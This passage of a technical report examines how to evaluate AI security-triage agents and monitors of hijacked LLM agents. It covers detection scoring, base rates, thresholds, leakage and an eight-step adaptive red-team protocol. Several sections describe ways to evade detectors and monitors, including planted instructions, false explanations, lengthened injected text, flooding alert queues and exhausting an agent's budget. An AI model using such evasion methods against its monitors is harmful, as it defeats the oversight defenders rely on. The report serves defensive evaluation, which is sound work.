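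AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Sol had earlier come close to finishing The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Zero Energy had taken five months to design, build and secure, and the two Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

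None of these ranges had an active defender. In April, AISI noted that its ranges did not penalize actions that would trigger alerts, and in July it still listed active defenders and alert penalties as missing. Zero Energy added automated endpoint protection (software that watches for malicious activity on each machine), but it had no security operations center and no human or AI incident response. Help Net Security lists other conditions that made the attack easier, including disabled model safeguards, a Windows protection that AISI had turned off, and a router error that let the attacker bypass some of the outer machines.

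*UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, in Infosecurity Magazine, quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security operations team. They also don't show that such a team would catch it. The strongest attackers have been tested on ranges without active defenders, while Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested defended networks against Opus 4.6, which is older and noisier. Nobody seems to have published a test of a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra against a defender that responds.

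## Scoring detection, false alarms and transfer to real conditions

In a contest between agents, the intruder either takes over a machine or doesn't. Most other tests produce a list of verdicts, and the tester has to decide which of them count as detections. That decision alone can move a detector's score from below 1% to above 90%.

### Events, alerts and campaigns

A single campaign may leave thousands of log events, raise dozens of alerts and affect several hosts (machines), so the detection rate depends on whether the tester counts events, alerts, hosts or campaigns. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, one rule produced 187 of the 225 attack alerts. An agent that caught only those 187 would have a detection rate of 83% but would miss every attack alert from the other rules.

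*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) rechecked the alarms of ThreaTrace, a detector that works on provenance graphs. ThreaTrace raised 994 alarms on a DARPA recording, but only 7 were for items that its own answer key lists as part of an attack. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real attacks, was 0.7%. ThreaTrace's own scoring rule gives 93.8%. That rule ignores false alarms up to two links away from an attack item. It also credits the detector with attack items up to two links away from an alarm, which brings the count to 12,847 hits from 994 alarms.

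The choice of answer key matters just as much. A detector called MAGIC has a precision of 94.4% when its alarms are scored against one published key for this recording, but less than 0.1% when the same alarms are scored against another. Moon and colleagues don't try to determine which key is right.

An analyst needs only one good alert to start investigating, so some researchers count a campaign as detected if the detector flags any part of it. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) accepts this as a measure of alerting, but several of the detectors it tested gave analysts too little context to find the rest of the attack. Other detectors report the same attack repeatedly, which *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) criticises for wasting analysts' time even when there are few false alarms.

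The headline detection rate is probably best calculated per campaign, because an organisation wants to know how many intrusions it would have noticed. The number of alerts per campaign and the share of the attack's steps that the agent found should be reported alongside it.

### Detection before the damage

An agent that reports a theft a week after the data left has detected the attack, but too late to prevent the theft. The tester should decide in advance which event counts as the damage, such as the first customer record leaving the network, and report separately how many attacks the agent detected before that event.

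Detection time should be measured up to when an alert reaches someone who can act on it. Moon and colleagues replayed one group of detectors in time order, with a cap of ten alerts. The detectors flagged two items from a real attack, but earlier alerts had filled the queue, so an analyst would have seen neither. With a higher cap, the analyst would have seen both. This was one episode in one recording, but an intruder who can set off harmless alerts could try to fill the queue on purpose.

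A fast response doesn't help if the agent acts against the wrong target. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested agents that can isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts while a simulated intruder moves from a phishing email towards stealing data. Each episode lasts up to 15 steps, and the score depends on the agent's actions rather than its report. Barnes ran four models on 40 episodes each. Every model identified the real threat whenever it acted, but all four also acted against something harmless in many episodes.

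| Model | Episodes in which it acted, of 40 | Of those, episodes with at least one wrong action | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 (83%) | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 (77%) | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 (72%) | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 (70%) | 9.0 |

Barnes divides the wrong actions by all 40 episodes, which gives Sonnet the lowest rate, 45%, and DeepSeek 65%. But Sonnet did nothing in 15 episodes, which lowered its rate. When the models acted, DeepSeek was wrong slightly less often than Sonnet. The scoring also has no penalty for letting the intruder carry on, so an agent could avoid all penalties for wrong actions by never acting. There don't seem to be published results for newer models.

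### Refusals, partial reads and lucky verdicts

A refusal must never count as a clean result. The same goes for a time-out, a crash or an answer that the software can't read, because in none of these cases has the agent found the evidence harmless. The right score depends on what the product does next:

| What the agent does | If the case is an attack | If the case is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flags it | Detection | False alarm |
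| Calls it benign after reading all the relevant evidence | Miss | Correct |
| Calls it benign after reading only part of the evidence | Miss, recorded as a reading failure | Not examined |
| Refuses, crashes or times out, and a person takes over | Passed on without a verdict | Extra work for analysts |
| Refuses, crashes or times out, and the case closes | Miss | Not examined |

Testers should report separately the cases an agent passes on without a verdict. If they count a passed-on attack as a detection, they must also count a passed-on harmless case as a false alarm. An agent that refuses every case would then have a detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, which correctly shows that it does not distinguish attacks from harmless cases.

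Counting refusals as flags can raise the false alarm rate enough to matter, even when refusals are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) ran a monitor on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and treated each of its 174 refusals as a flag, which is the monitor's default for unreadable answers. The monitor flagged 3.8% of harmless cases, compared with 2.8% without the refusals.

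When an agent reads only part of its input, the problem is harder to notice because the agent still gives a confident answer. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) found that about 49% of the software functions with known vulnerabilities it examined were longer than 512 tokens, a common limit in such studies. A model with that limit never receives the whole of these longer functions, so a wrong answer about one is weak evidence about the model's judgement.

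Some correct verdicts also come from the wrong evidence. When Moon and colleagues padded attacks with extra activity, the padding itself could trigger an alert on a process that belonged to the attack. The alert counted as a hit, although it didn't show that the detector had identified the original attack. A tester can check for this by removing the harmful step and leaving everything else in place. If the agent still labels the case malicious, its verdict didn't depend on that step.

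Barnes measures the share of actions that an agent takes only after fetching trusted evidence about the target. This share ranged from 38% for GPT-5.2 to 54% for DeepSeek 3.2. The other 46% to 62% of actions lacked such evidence, whether or not they were correct.

### Precision when attacks are rare

The detection rate and the false-positive rate describe an agent, but an analyst experiences precision. It also depends on the base rate, the share of all examined cases that are attacks:

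precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Suppose an agent examines 10,000 cases, of which 1% are attacks. It detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless cases. It raises 90 true alerts from the 100 attacks and 198 false ones from the 9,900 harmless cases. Precision is 90 out of 288, or 31%, so more than two in three alerts are false.

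If the agent caught all 100 attacks, precision would rise only to 34%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.2% instead would raise it to 82%.

Of the 9,712 cases the agent clears, 10 are attacks, so its benign verdicts are right 99.9% of the time. But an agent that cleared every case without reading it would be right 99% of the time.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that when intrusions are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. He expected people to start ignoring an alarm that is wrong half the time. His evidence came from studies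 of power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security.

An agent that triages alerts has an easier task than Axelsson's detector because the detection rules have already discarded most harmless records. But most test sets still contain a far higher share of attacks than a real alert queue. In the study by Tsegai and colleagues, 18% of the alerts were attacks, and the improved agent's precision was about 95%. At the same detection and false-positive rates, its precision would be about 45% if 1% of alerts were attacks, and about 8% if 0.1% were.

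The overall detection rate can also hide an evasion problem. Suppose 20 of the 100 attacks are evasive, and the agent detects 8 of those (40%) and 72 of the 80 ordinary ones (90%). Its overall rate is 80%, only 10 points below its rate on ordinary attacks, even though it misses most of the evasive ones. If every attacker started using evasive attacks, the detection rate would fall to 40%. Nobody knows what share of real attacks will be evasive next year, so reports should always give the two rates separately.

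### A good ranking with mostly false alarms

Abbasi and colleagues measured how much these choices matter for detectors that check whether someone hijacked an AI agent with planted instructions. The detectors read the record of what the agent did, for example with a company's email or payments. A SOC agent also searches records for rare attacks, but it looks for different things, so the scores don't carry over.

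Abbasi and colleagues first audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. Where the test data included both normal and anomalous cases, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of it. No evaluation varied that share. Six reported no test on data from a second benchmark or source, and only one included attackers who adapt to the detector. The team found the papers through targeted searches rather than a systematic review, so they may have missed some.

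They then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent records. Their main measure of ranking was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC compares one attack with one harmless case at a time, it doesn't depend on how rare attacks are.

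One simple detector, which used the agent's behaviour and the tools it called, had an AUROC of 0.879. With a threshold chosen to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data, it caught 77% of those in the test and flagged 19% of the other cases. If 2% of sessions were attacks, then out of 1,000 sessions it would flag about 15 of the 20 attacks and 188 harmless sessions. Its precision would be 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

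Precision depended almost as much on the kind of harmless session as on the number. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.117 with only ordinary sessions and 0.039 with only hard negatives. A developer could triple the reported precision by leaving out the hard negatives, so a precision figure means little without a description of the harmless sessions used.

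### Unfamiliar tools and a second benchmark

A company's agents may use tools that weren't in the detector's training data. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding the tools' names from three detectors they had trained.

| What the detector uses | AUROC, all tools familiar | AUROC, no tools familiar | False-positive rate, all familiar | False-positive rate, none familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
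| General behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Behaviour and the order of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |

The best detector became the worst as more tool calls involved unfamiliar tools, and the ranking had already begun to change when about half of them did. The most sophisticated detector had a special input for unknown tools, but its training data contained none, so it had never learned what that input meant. Randomly hiding some tool names during training largely fixed this. The detector's false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7%, and its AUROC fell only to 0.794.

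A security agent faces similar changes when a customer's log sources or security products differ from those in the test. A vendor could report what share of a customer's data comes from sources the test covered, as Abbasi and colleagues do for familiar tools. A language model may cope better because it can guess what an unfamiliar tool does from its name. But when Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from the language-model monitor on Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC also fell by 0.091.

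The trained detectors did even worse on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of five commercial models from 2024 and early 2025. Every detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52 there, which is no better than guessing. Attacks in AgentDojo are detectable, though, because the same kinds of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks.

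The detector that read the full text scored 0.999 on AgentDrift but 0.520 on AgentDojo. It seems to have learned how each benchmark was written. For example, the word "2026" appeared in 74% of AgentDrift's harmless training records and 5% of its attacks. In AgentDojo, searching for five fixed phrases, which an attacker can avoid, was almost enough to separate successful attacks from harmless runs.

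Attackers could directly control some of the cues. Several detectors relied on the length of the text the agent had read, and attackers write part of that text. When the team lengthened the planted text, the detection rate of the detector that used tool counts fell from 77% to 3%. The team didn't check whether the longer attacks would still have worked, so the result doesn't show how often working attacks would evade detection.

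AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did transfer. It uses a language model to read the user's request and the agent's actions and check whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. It needs no training on either benchmark. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The monitor still raised too many false alarms. With Llama, its own decision rule flagged 90% of the hijacked runs on AgentDojo and 17% of the harmless ones. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 0.096, so about nine in ten alerts would be false. With Sonnet 5.5, precision would be 0.320 on AgentDojo but 0.054 on AgentDrift, where the monitor flagged 31% of non-attacks. Knowing which monitor and model were used is therefore not enough to predict precision.

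The study compares only one pair of benchmarks, in one direction, with just 392 harmless runs in AgentDojo and no adaptive attacker. Meta had already evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo, so the results may slightly overstate how well the monitor transfers.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

With almost any detector, testers can lower the alert threshold to miss fewer attacks, but this produces more false alarms. If they choose the threshold after seeing the results, the score reflects performance at the best setting for that test, which nobody could have known beforehand.

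Language-model agents often have no numerical threshold, but the tester makes an equivalent choice by deciding whether "suspicious" counts as a detection. For GPT-5.5 Pro in the study by Choi and colleagues, that decision changes the attack's success rate from 0% to 71%. The developer's choice of instructions also works like a threshold. Suppose a developer tries 20 sets of instructions on the same 50 attacks, and each set has a true detection rate of 80%. If their results vary independently, the best set will typically score about 90%, and the developer is likely to advertise that score.

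Moon and colleagues measured this kind of inflation. In four of the nine detector implementations they inspected, the developers' code used the attack labels of the test data to choose settings or the final version of the model. The team trained two of these detectors 40 times each on each of two recordings, then compared the version with the best test score with the last version from training, which was chosen without the test labels. The last version's average score was lower by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest drop was from 0.755 to 0.423. The same detector scored better on each recording either way, so this mistake can make scores badly wrong without changing the ranking.

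One common way to set a threshold without attack labels is to flag anything that scores higher than every case in a set of harmless ones. The size of that set then determines the false-positive rate. If new harmless cases resemble the old ones, each has a 1 in N + 1 chance of scoring higher than all N earlier cases. With 999 earlier cases, 10,000 new ones would produce about ten false alarms. When Moon and colleagues shrank the set of harmless cases for one detector and changed nothing else, the typical number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

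A threshold should also be the same for every part of a test. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, criticise developers of prompt-injection detectors for tuning a new threshold for each dataset or not disclosing the one they used. For their own detector, they chose one threshold that kept false positives at or below 1% and applied it to all 16 datasets. Earlier, their software had set a separate threshold in each of five rounds of testing, ranging from 0.20 to 0.65. They describe these thresholds as tightly clustered, which seems an overstatement, although the detector's overall score hardly changed between rounds.

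Vendors may also get to adjust their products partway through a test. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes a round in which MITRE gave vendors a day after the first detection tests to change their configuration, such as by adding detection rules or collecting more data, and then try again. A retest shows whether a product can be fixed, but only the first result shows how it would have handled an attack its vendor hadn't seen. MITRE also added background noise and tracked false positives in that round, which makes the first result more informative.

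### Separating evasion from random variation

The variation between runs that Choi measured can look like evasion. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of detecting any attack on each run. A tester runs 100 attacks and the agent catches 80. The tester then makes a change that has no effect and reruns the 80 that the agent caught. The agent will miss about 16 of them by chance, and the tester will report an evasion rate of 20%.

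Running the original attacks a second time exposes this error. If the agent misses 16 of the 80 altered attacks and also misses 16 of the 80 original attacks on the second run, the alteration had no effect. If it misses 36 altered attacks and 16 original ones, the alteration probably caused about 20 of the misses.

Tests should run each attack with and without the evasion, because attacks differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. Only pairs in which the agent's verdict changes give evidence of the evasion's effect. Suppose the agent detects the original but misses the evasive version in 12 pairs, and does the opposite in 3. If the evasion had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance that at least 12 of the 15 would favor the attacker would be about 1.8%, so the result is unlikely to be luck. Testers should report both counts, because the 3 opposite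 changes are evidence of how much the agent's verdicts vary.

Ten runs on each of 40 attacks produce 400 verdicts but still cover only 40 attacks, so repeated runs don't replace more attacks. To calculate the uncertainty for AgentDojo, Abbasi and colleagues grouped the runs by user task. They resampled the 117 groups with replacement 2,000 times, recalculated the results each time, and used the middle 95% of those results as the margin of error. Treating all 2,686 runs as independent could have made the results look more certain than they are.

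Even settings meant to remove randomness may not remove all of it. Abbasi and colleagues set Llama to choose the most likely answer every time, repeated 500 of the monitor's calls, and got the same conclusion in 97% of them. The monitor flags a whole session if it objects to any step, so one changed answer can change the result for the session. The chance of at least one changed answer grows with the number of steps, and would be about 26% in a ten-step session if the changes were independent.

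Chance also affects the scores of systems that developers train themselves, because training the same detector twice can produce different results. Guerra and colleagues report averages over several training runs and how much the runs vary. A developer who sees the results and publishes only the best run can make the detector look better than it usually is.

### What zero misses can prove

In the test by Choi and colleagues, neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.7 called any of the 35 disguised Windows files benign. The true rate of benign verdicts could still be about 8%. If that rate is p, the chance of getting none in 35 independent trials is (1 − p)^35, which drops to 5% when p is about 8.2%, the one-sided 95% upper bound.

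If an agent misses no attacks, a tester needs 59 trials to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%, 299 to show that it is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. The same numbers apply to false alarms, where the small rates matter most.

 

Abbasi and colleagues trained a full-text detector that flagged none of the 825 harmless cases in its AgentDrift test, including 225 hard negatives. They calculate that its precision could still be as low as 0.771 when 2% of cases are attacks, because 825 cases are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of about 0.4%. If only 0.1% of cases were attacks, the same false-positive rate would make most alerts false.

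The bound also holds only for attacks from the same source as those in the test, which for the 35 files means one malware collection and one cover story. If a tester makes 300 attacks from one template, the agent may catch all of them for the same reason, so the evidence is closer to one trial than to 300. The bound does not hold against an adaptive attacker, who looks for attacks that the sample left out.

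### Test data the model has already seen

A test overstates a model's performance if information about the answers reached the model beforehand. As Abbasi and colleagues recount, TESSERACT showed in 2019 that unrealistic splits between training and test data inflate the results of malware classifiers, and Arp and colleagues catalogued this and similar mistakes in 2022. A detector trained on files from December and tested on files from June of the same year has an advantage that no real product has. A time-ordered split avoids this by using only training data that predates the test data.

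A detector's training data can still reflect information it would not have in real use. Moon and colleagues found that MAGIC's training data includes events from after the test period, and that its software removes training events connected to items in the attack labels. Guerra and colleagues kept such items in. A process that takes part in an attack during the test period may have behaved normally earlier, and a real detector would have learned from that behaviour without knowing about the later attack.

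Testers usually don't know what a language model's training data contained. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024 and found at least one of nine common pitfalls in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of these problems. In one experiment, including 20% of the test data in a model's additional training raised its F1 score (a combination of precision and detection rate) by 0.08 to 0.11.

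*Beyond Success Rate* tests models on 31 questions about two intrusions in a public dataset that the software company Splunk released for a security competition. The models normally search the logs for the answers. A simple check for leaked answers gives them no tools or logs, only the question, with or without the answers to earlier questions.

| Model | Question only | No logs, but earlier answers | With logs and tools |
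|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |

Three of the models earned at least half the points without seeing any evidence. They may have memorised published solutions, and some answers may also be easy to guess. Sol and Fable have similar scores with the logs, but Fable's score is a much better sign that it can investigate. Subtracting each model's score without evidence from its score with the logs wouldn't give a fair ranking, since a model that remembers an answer might also have been able to find it.

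The safest test uses unpublished incidents. A published incident from after the model's training data ends also works, but only until the next model comes out. In evasion tests, the altered attacks need to be kept secret along with the answers, because a model that has read about a disguise may recognise it without being any better at spotting new ones.

Comparing an agent with a simple detector can also reveal whether a test rewards shallow cues. Guerra and colleagues built a detector that flags only programs whose names or locations didn't appear in the training data. On their four main datasets, it matched or beat the trained detectors they had selected on important measures. It would miss an intruder who uses programs already on the machine, so an agent that scores no better on such data hasn't shown that it can detect such an intruder either.

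Results can also change after the test. *Beyond Success Rate* reports a second set of GPT-5.6 scores from late July 2026, after OpenAI had verified the testers' account. Sol's score on the Splunk questions fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, and Terra's and Luna's fell by similar amounts. The paper doesn't attribute the drop to verification, because the different test date or changes to OpenAI's systems could also explain it. A buyer who knows only the model's name can't tell which score to expect. Evertz and colleagues recommend naming the exact version, and a SOC should also rerun part of the test whenever the model, its instructions or its data sources change.

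### Counting the cost

A test with a generous budget may evaluate an agent that no SOC could afford to run. *Beyond Success Rate* therefore caps the spending on each question, usually at $2.10, and counts a run that exceeds the cap as a failure. The cap covers the model and paid lookups but not computing infrastructure or analysts' time.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the Splunk questions, and its 93 runs cost $28.80, or about 31 cents each. DeepSeek v4 Flash made seven times as many tool calls, cost $43.50 and scored 73.0%. Doubling its spending cap to $4.20 raised the score only to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. The tests didn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

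In the paper, raising the budget from a cap of $0.80 to the full amount improved Opus 4.8's score by 19 percentage points on a set of hacking challenges and by 3 on the investigations. Opus had little room to improve on the investigations, where it already scored 91% under the lower cap, and the hacking challenges weren't intrusions into a defended network. The results therefore don't establish that a larger budget would help real attackers more than defenders.

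If triaging an alert cost as much as one of these questions, a SOC with 20,000 alerts a day would spend about $6,200 a day. A vendor might therefore use a cheaper model or a lower cap in the product than in the published test.

Investigating false alarms can cost more than running the model. In the example with 10,000 cases, the agent raised 198 false alerts. At 30 minutes each, Google's figure for a typical alert, an analyst would need 99 hours to review them. An agent that costs twice as much to run but raises half as many false alarms could easily be cheaper overall.

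Attackers can also exploit a spending cap by filling the logs with activity that looks worth investigating, so that the agent uses up its budget before it reaches the evidence that matters. An evasion test should use the same cap that the customer will use, and an investigation that runs out of money should be scored the same as one that times out.

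## A test protocol for real robustness

A tester can combine the methods described so far into one eight-step procedure. Suppose a company with 1,500 employees wants an AI agent to triage its alerts. The company, the agent and their numbers are invented. The company's detection rules raise 400 alerts a day, about 2 of which come from real attacks. The agent investigates every alert and either closes it or passes it to two analysts, who can check about 20 a day.

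### Step 1: State the claim and the attacker

The tester first writes down what the agent is supposed to achieve, and against whom. Here the claim is that the agent detects at least 80% of attacks by an outsider who has practised on a copy of it, with up to 20 attempts per attack. The agent must also pass on to the analysts at most 4% of harmless alerts. This limit is based on what the analysts can review in a working day, since 4% of 398 harmless alerts is 16. An attack counts as detected if the agent passes on at least one of its alerts before the intruder copies any customer records.

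*The Attacker Moves Second* distinguishes three levels of access: the attacker can see inside the model, see its output with probabilities, or see only its final output. The company chooses the third, because a criminal could probably get a trial version of the agent but couldn't look inside its model. In this test, the attacker also doesn't have the company's instructions or logs and can't change stored records. A good result therefore wouldn't show that the agent can detect an attack by a dishonest administrator.

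Testers who write their claim after the test can choose one that fits the results. Abbasi and colleagues guarded against this in one part of their study by registering a hash (a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes) of their plan before they ran the AlignmentCheck monitor. They predicted that the monitor's precision at a 2% attack rate would stay below 0.5 on both benchmarks, even at the top of the margin of error. The prediction held with Llama 3.3 70B but failed with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and they reported the failure.

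### Step 2: Freeze the whole system

The tester records the model version, instructions, search tools, thresholds, spending cap, the software that shortens search results, and what happens when the agent refuses or times out. Nobody changes these until the test is over. Otherwise a vendor could make the agent flag more activity in the detection test and less in the false-alarm test, and get good scores on both even though no single version of the agent achieved both.

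The company's agent uses a model hosted by another firm, so the model could change without notice. The tester therefore runs the same 50 cases at the start and end of the test. If the verdicts differ more than they do between two runs on the same day, something has probably changed.

If the agent remembers earlier cases, the tester also saves the agent's memory and restores it before each attack, so that text planted in one test can't affect the next. A real attacker might plant text in one alert to influence a verdict weeks later, so the tester needs a separate test for this. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions.

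### Step 3: Measure ordinary detection and false alarms

The tester runs 100 ordinary attacks and 2,000 harmless alerts from the company's queue. Analysts first recheck the harmless alerts, since a real queue may contain unnoticed attacks.

The agent detects 90 of the attacks and passes on 60 of the 2,000 harmless alerts, or 3%. With a sample of this size, the true rate could be as high as about 3.7%, which is still within the limit. On a normal day, the analysts would get about 12 false alerts and just under 2 real ones.

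Without this step, an agent that passes on nearly everything would look robust to every evasion. The step can also save money. If the agent had detected only 50 ordinary attacks, it would already have failed, and the company wouldn't need to pay anyone to attack it.

The tester then reruns the 90 detected attacks unchanged, and the agent misses 3. If the agent misses only 3 or 4 when an evasion is applied, the evasion may therefore have had no effect.

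### Step 4: Run known evasions from all four routes

For each of the 90 detected attacks, the tester makes one version with planted text, one with a false explanation, one that hides the evidence where the agent doesn't look, and one that resembles normal work. The tester checks on an isolated copy of the network that every version still causes the original attack's harm. The harmless alerts include matching cases, such as an administrator using the same tools as the intruder.

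Each route needs more than one trick, because small differences in method can greatly change the results. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) reports results from Picus Labs for Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords. Companies' defences blocked it 94% of the time when it read passwords from the memory of LSASS, the Windows login process. They blocked it 17% of the time when it used other parts of memory and 3% when it used the local registry, a Windows settings database. These figures are for blocking by ordinary security products, not detection by AI agents, but testing an agent with only the first method would be just as misleading.

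Known evasions take little effort to run, and testers can use the same set to compare one version of an agent with the next. But a vendor can prepare for them, so a good result shows only that the agent resists known evasions.

### Step 5: Pay an independent team to adapt

The company hires a team with no ties to the vendor and gives it a copy of the agent. A vendor's own staff may stop looking once the result is good enough to advertise, and they tend to try the attacks they had in mind when they built the defence. The company can pay a bonus for each working evasion to give the team a reason to keep looking.

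Two of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* show how much results can differ between fixed and adaptive attacks. One marks parts of the text with special symbols, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. People found 265 successful attacks against the first defence and 178 against the second.

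In the example, the team makes up to 20 attempts per attack by each route and sees the copy's verdict and explanation every time. The tester then runs each version that fools the copy against the agent as the company has set it up, because it may fail there. The table shows how many of the 100 attacks the agent still detects. The 10 it missed in step 3 count as missed throughout, since the attacker can leave them as they are.

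| Route (invented results) | Known evasion | Up to 5 attempts | Up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | 86 | 79 | 71 |
| False explanation | 81 | 66 | 52 |
| Evidence the agent doesn't read | 83 | 61 | 58 |
| Resembling normal activity | 76 | 68 | 61 |
| Attacks that no route could hide | 68 | 49 | 34 |

The last row needs careful reading because it gives the attacker four times as many attempts (4, 20 and 80 instead of 1, 5 and 20). When the attacker has 20 attempts per attack, the agent detects 52 attacks if all 20 attempts use false explanations and 49 if the attacker makes 5 by each route. The result for the budget in the claim is therefore 49%, far below the promised 80%.

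The known version of planted text had almost no effect, since the agent lost 4 detections and would probably have lost about 3 by chance. After 20 attempts, the agent had lost 19 detections. A tester who had stopped after step 4 would have concluded that planted text didn't work on this agent.

### Step 6: Try held-out attacks and a second environment

The tester set aside 60 attacks at the start, and neither the vendor nor the attacking team has seen them. The agent detects 50 of them (83%) in their ordinary form, and the difference from 90% could be chance. The attacking team then applies its methods to these attacks, with 5 attempts by each route, and the agent detects 28 (47%). This is close to the 49% on the main set, so the poor result wasn't specific to those 100 attacks.

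The second environment is the network of a sister company that uses more Linux servers and a different cloud provider. There the agent detects 39 of 60 ordinary attacks (65%) and passes on 80 of 1,000 harmless alerts (8%). At 400 alerts a day, the sister company would get about 32 false alerts, which is more than two analysts could check. Testing only in the first network would have suggested that the company could safely buy the same agent.

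A low score in a new environment might also mean that the records there don't contain enough evidence. Abbasi and colleagues ruled this out for AgentDojo using detectors trained on it. The tester in the example gives the same 60 cases to experienced analysts, who find 54, which shows that the agent missed evidence that was in the records.

Changing the threshold may not fix this for the sister company. Abbasi and colleagues reset thresholds using 200 unlabelled records from the new setting. One detector still flagged more than a fifth of non-attacks on average, and another caught only 12% to 27% of attacks when 2% of sessions were attacks.

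### Step 7: Report the worst result by route and budget

The report should include the full table, the false-positive rate, the attacker's level of access and the size of the team. Averaging the four routes at 20 attempts would give a detection rate of about 60%, but an attacker doesn't have to use them equally.

With 100 attacks, the margin of error on the 49% is about 10 percentage points either way. This margin accounts for chance in which attacks the tester included, but not for the skill of the team.

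The company could still use the agent but send every alert about the servers that hold customer records straight to the analysts, much as Canale's pipeline did with high-risk alerts. If those servers raise six alerts a day, the analysts would have about 20 to check in total, which they can just manage.

### Step 8: Repeat after any change

Suppose the vendor updates the agent to check the claims a file contains about itself. When the tester reruns the false explanations that worked best before, the new version detects 84 of the 100 attacks. This is only a static test for the new version, so it wouldn't justify announcing that the problem is fixed. When the tester makes 20 fresh attempts per attack, detection falls to 67, which is better than 52 but still well short of 80.

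The false-positive rate has also risen from 3% to 5%, or about 20 false alerts a day. Those alerts take up all of the analysts' time, so the other half of the claim no longer holds.

After a small change, such as a vendor's edit to one sentence in the agent's instructions, a company can rerun steps 3 and 4 automatically. It can't hire an attacking team every time, so it can save steps 5 and 6 for a new model, a new tool or a change in what the agent reads. A small change may still matter, so the company should also repeat the full test from time to time.

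### Which evidence supports which claim

Vendors often use evidence for one claim to support a stronger one. For example, Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared analysts with and without an agent from the vendor Dropzone AI on simulated cases. With the agent, analysts finished 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. This is evidence that the agent helps analysts, but not that it can resist an attacker trying to mislead it.

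| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration on a few cases | The agent can carry out an investigation | How often it is right |
| Analysts compared with and without the agent | It makes analysts faster or more accurate on such cases | How it does when it closes alerts alone |
| Ordinary attacks only | It detects known attacks | Whether it flags everything |
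| Ordinary attacks and realistic harmless cases, with settings fixed beforehand | It detects known attacks with a tolerable number of false alarms | Any effect of evasion |
| Known evasions from all four routes | It resists these particular tricks | What a revised trick would do |
| An independent team with stated access and a stated number of attempts | It resists an informed attacker with this budget, as far as this team could find | What a better team or a larger budget would achieve |
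| The same, with held-out attacks and a second environment | The result probably holds for similar attacks and networks | Very different networks and new kinds of attack |
| A rule outside the model that sends certain alerts to people | An attacker can't get those alerts closed by misleading the model | Whether the attack raises such an alert, and whether people respond in time |

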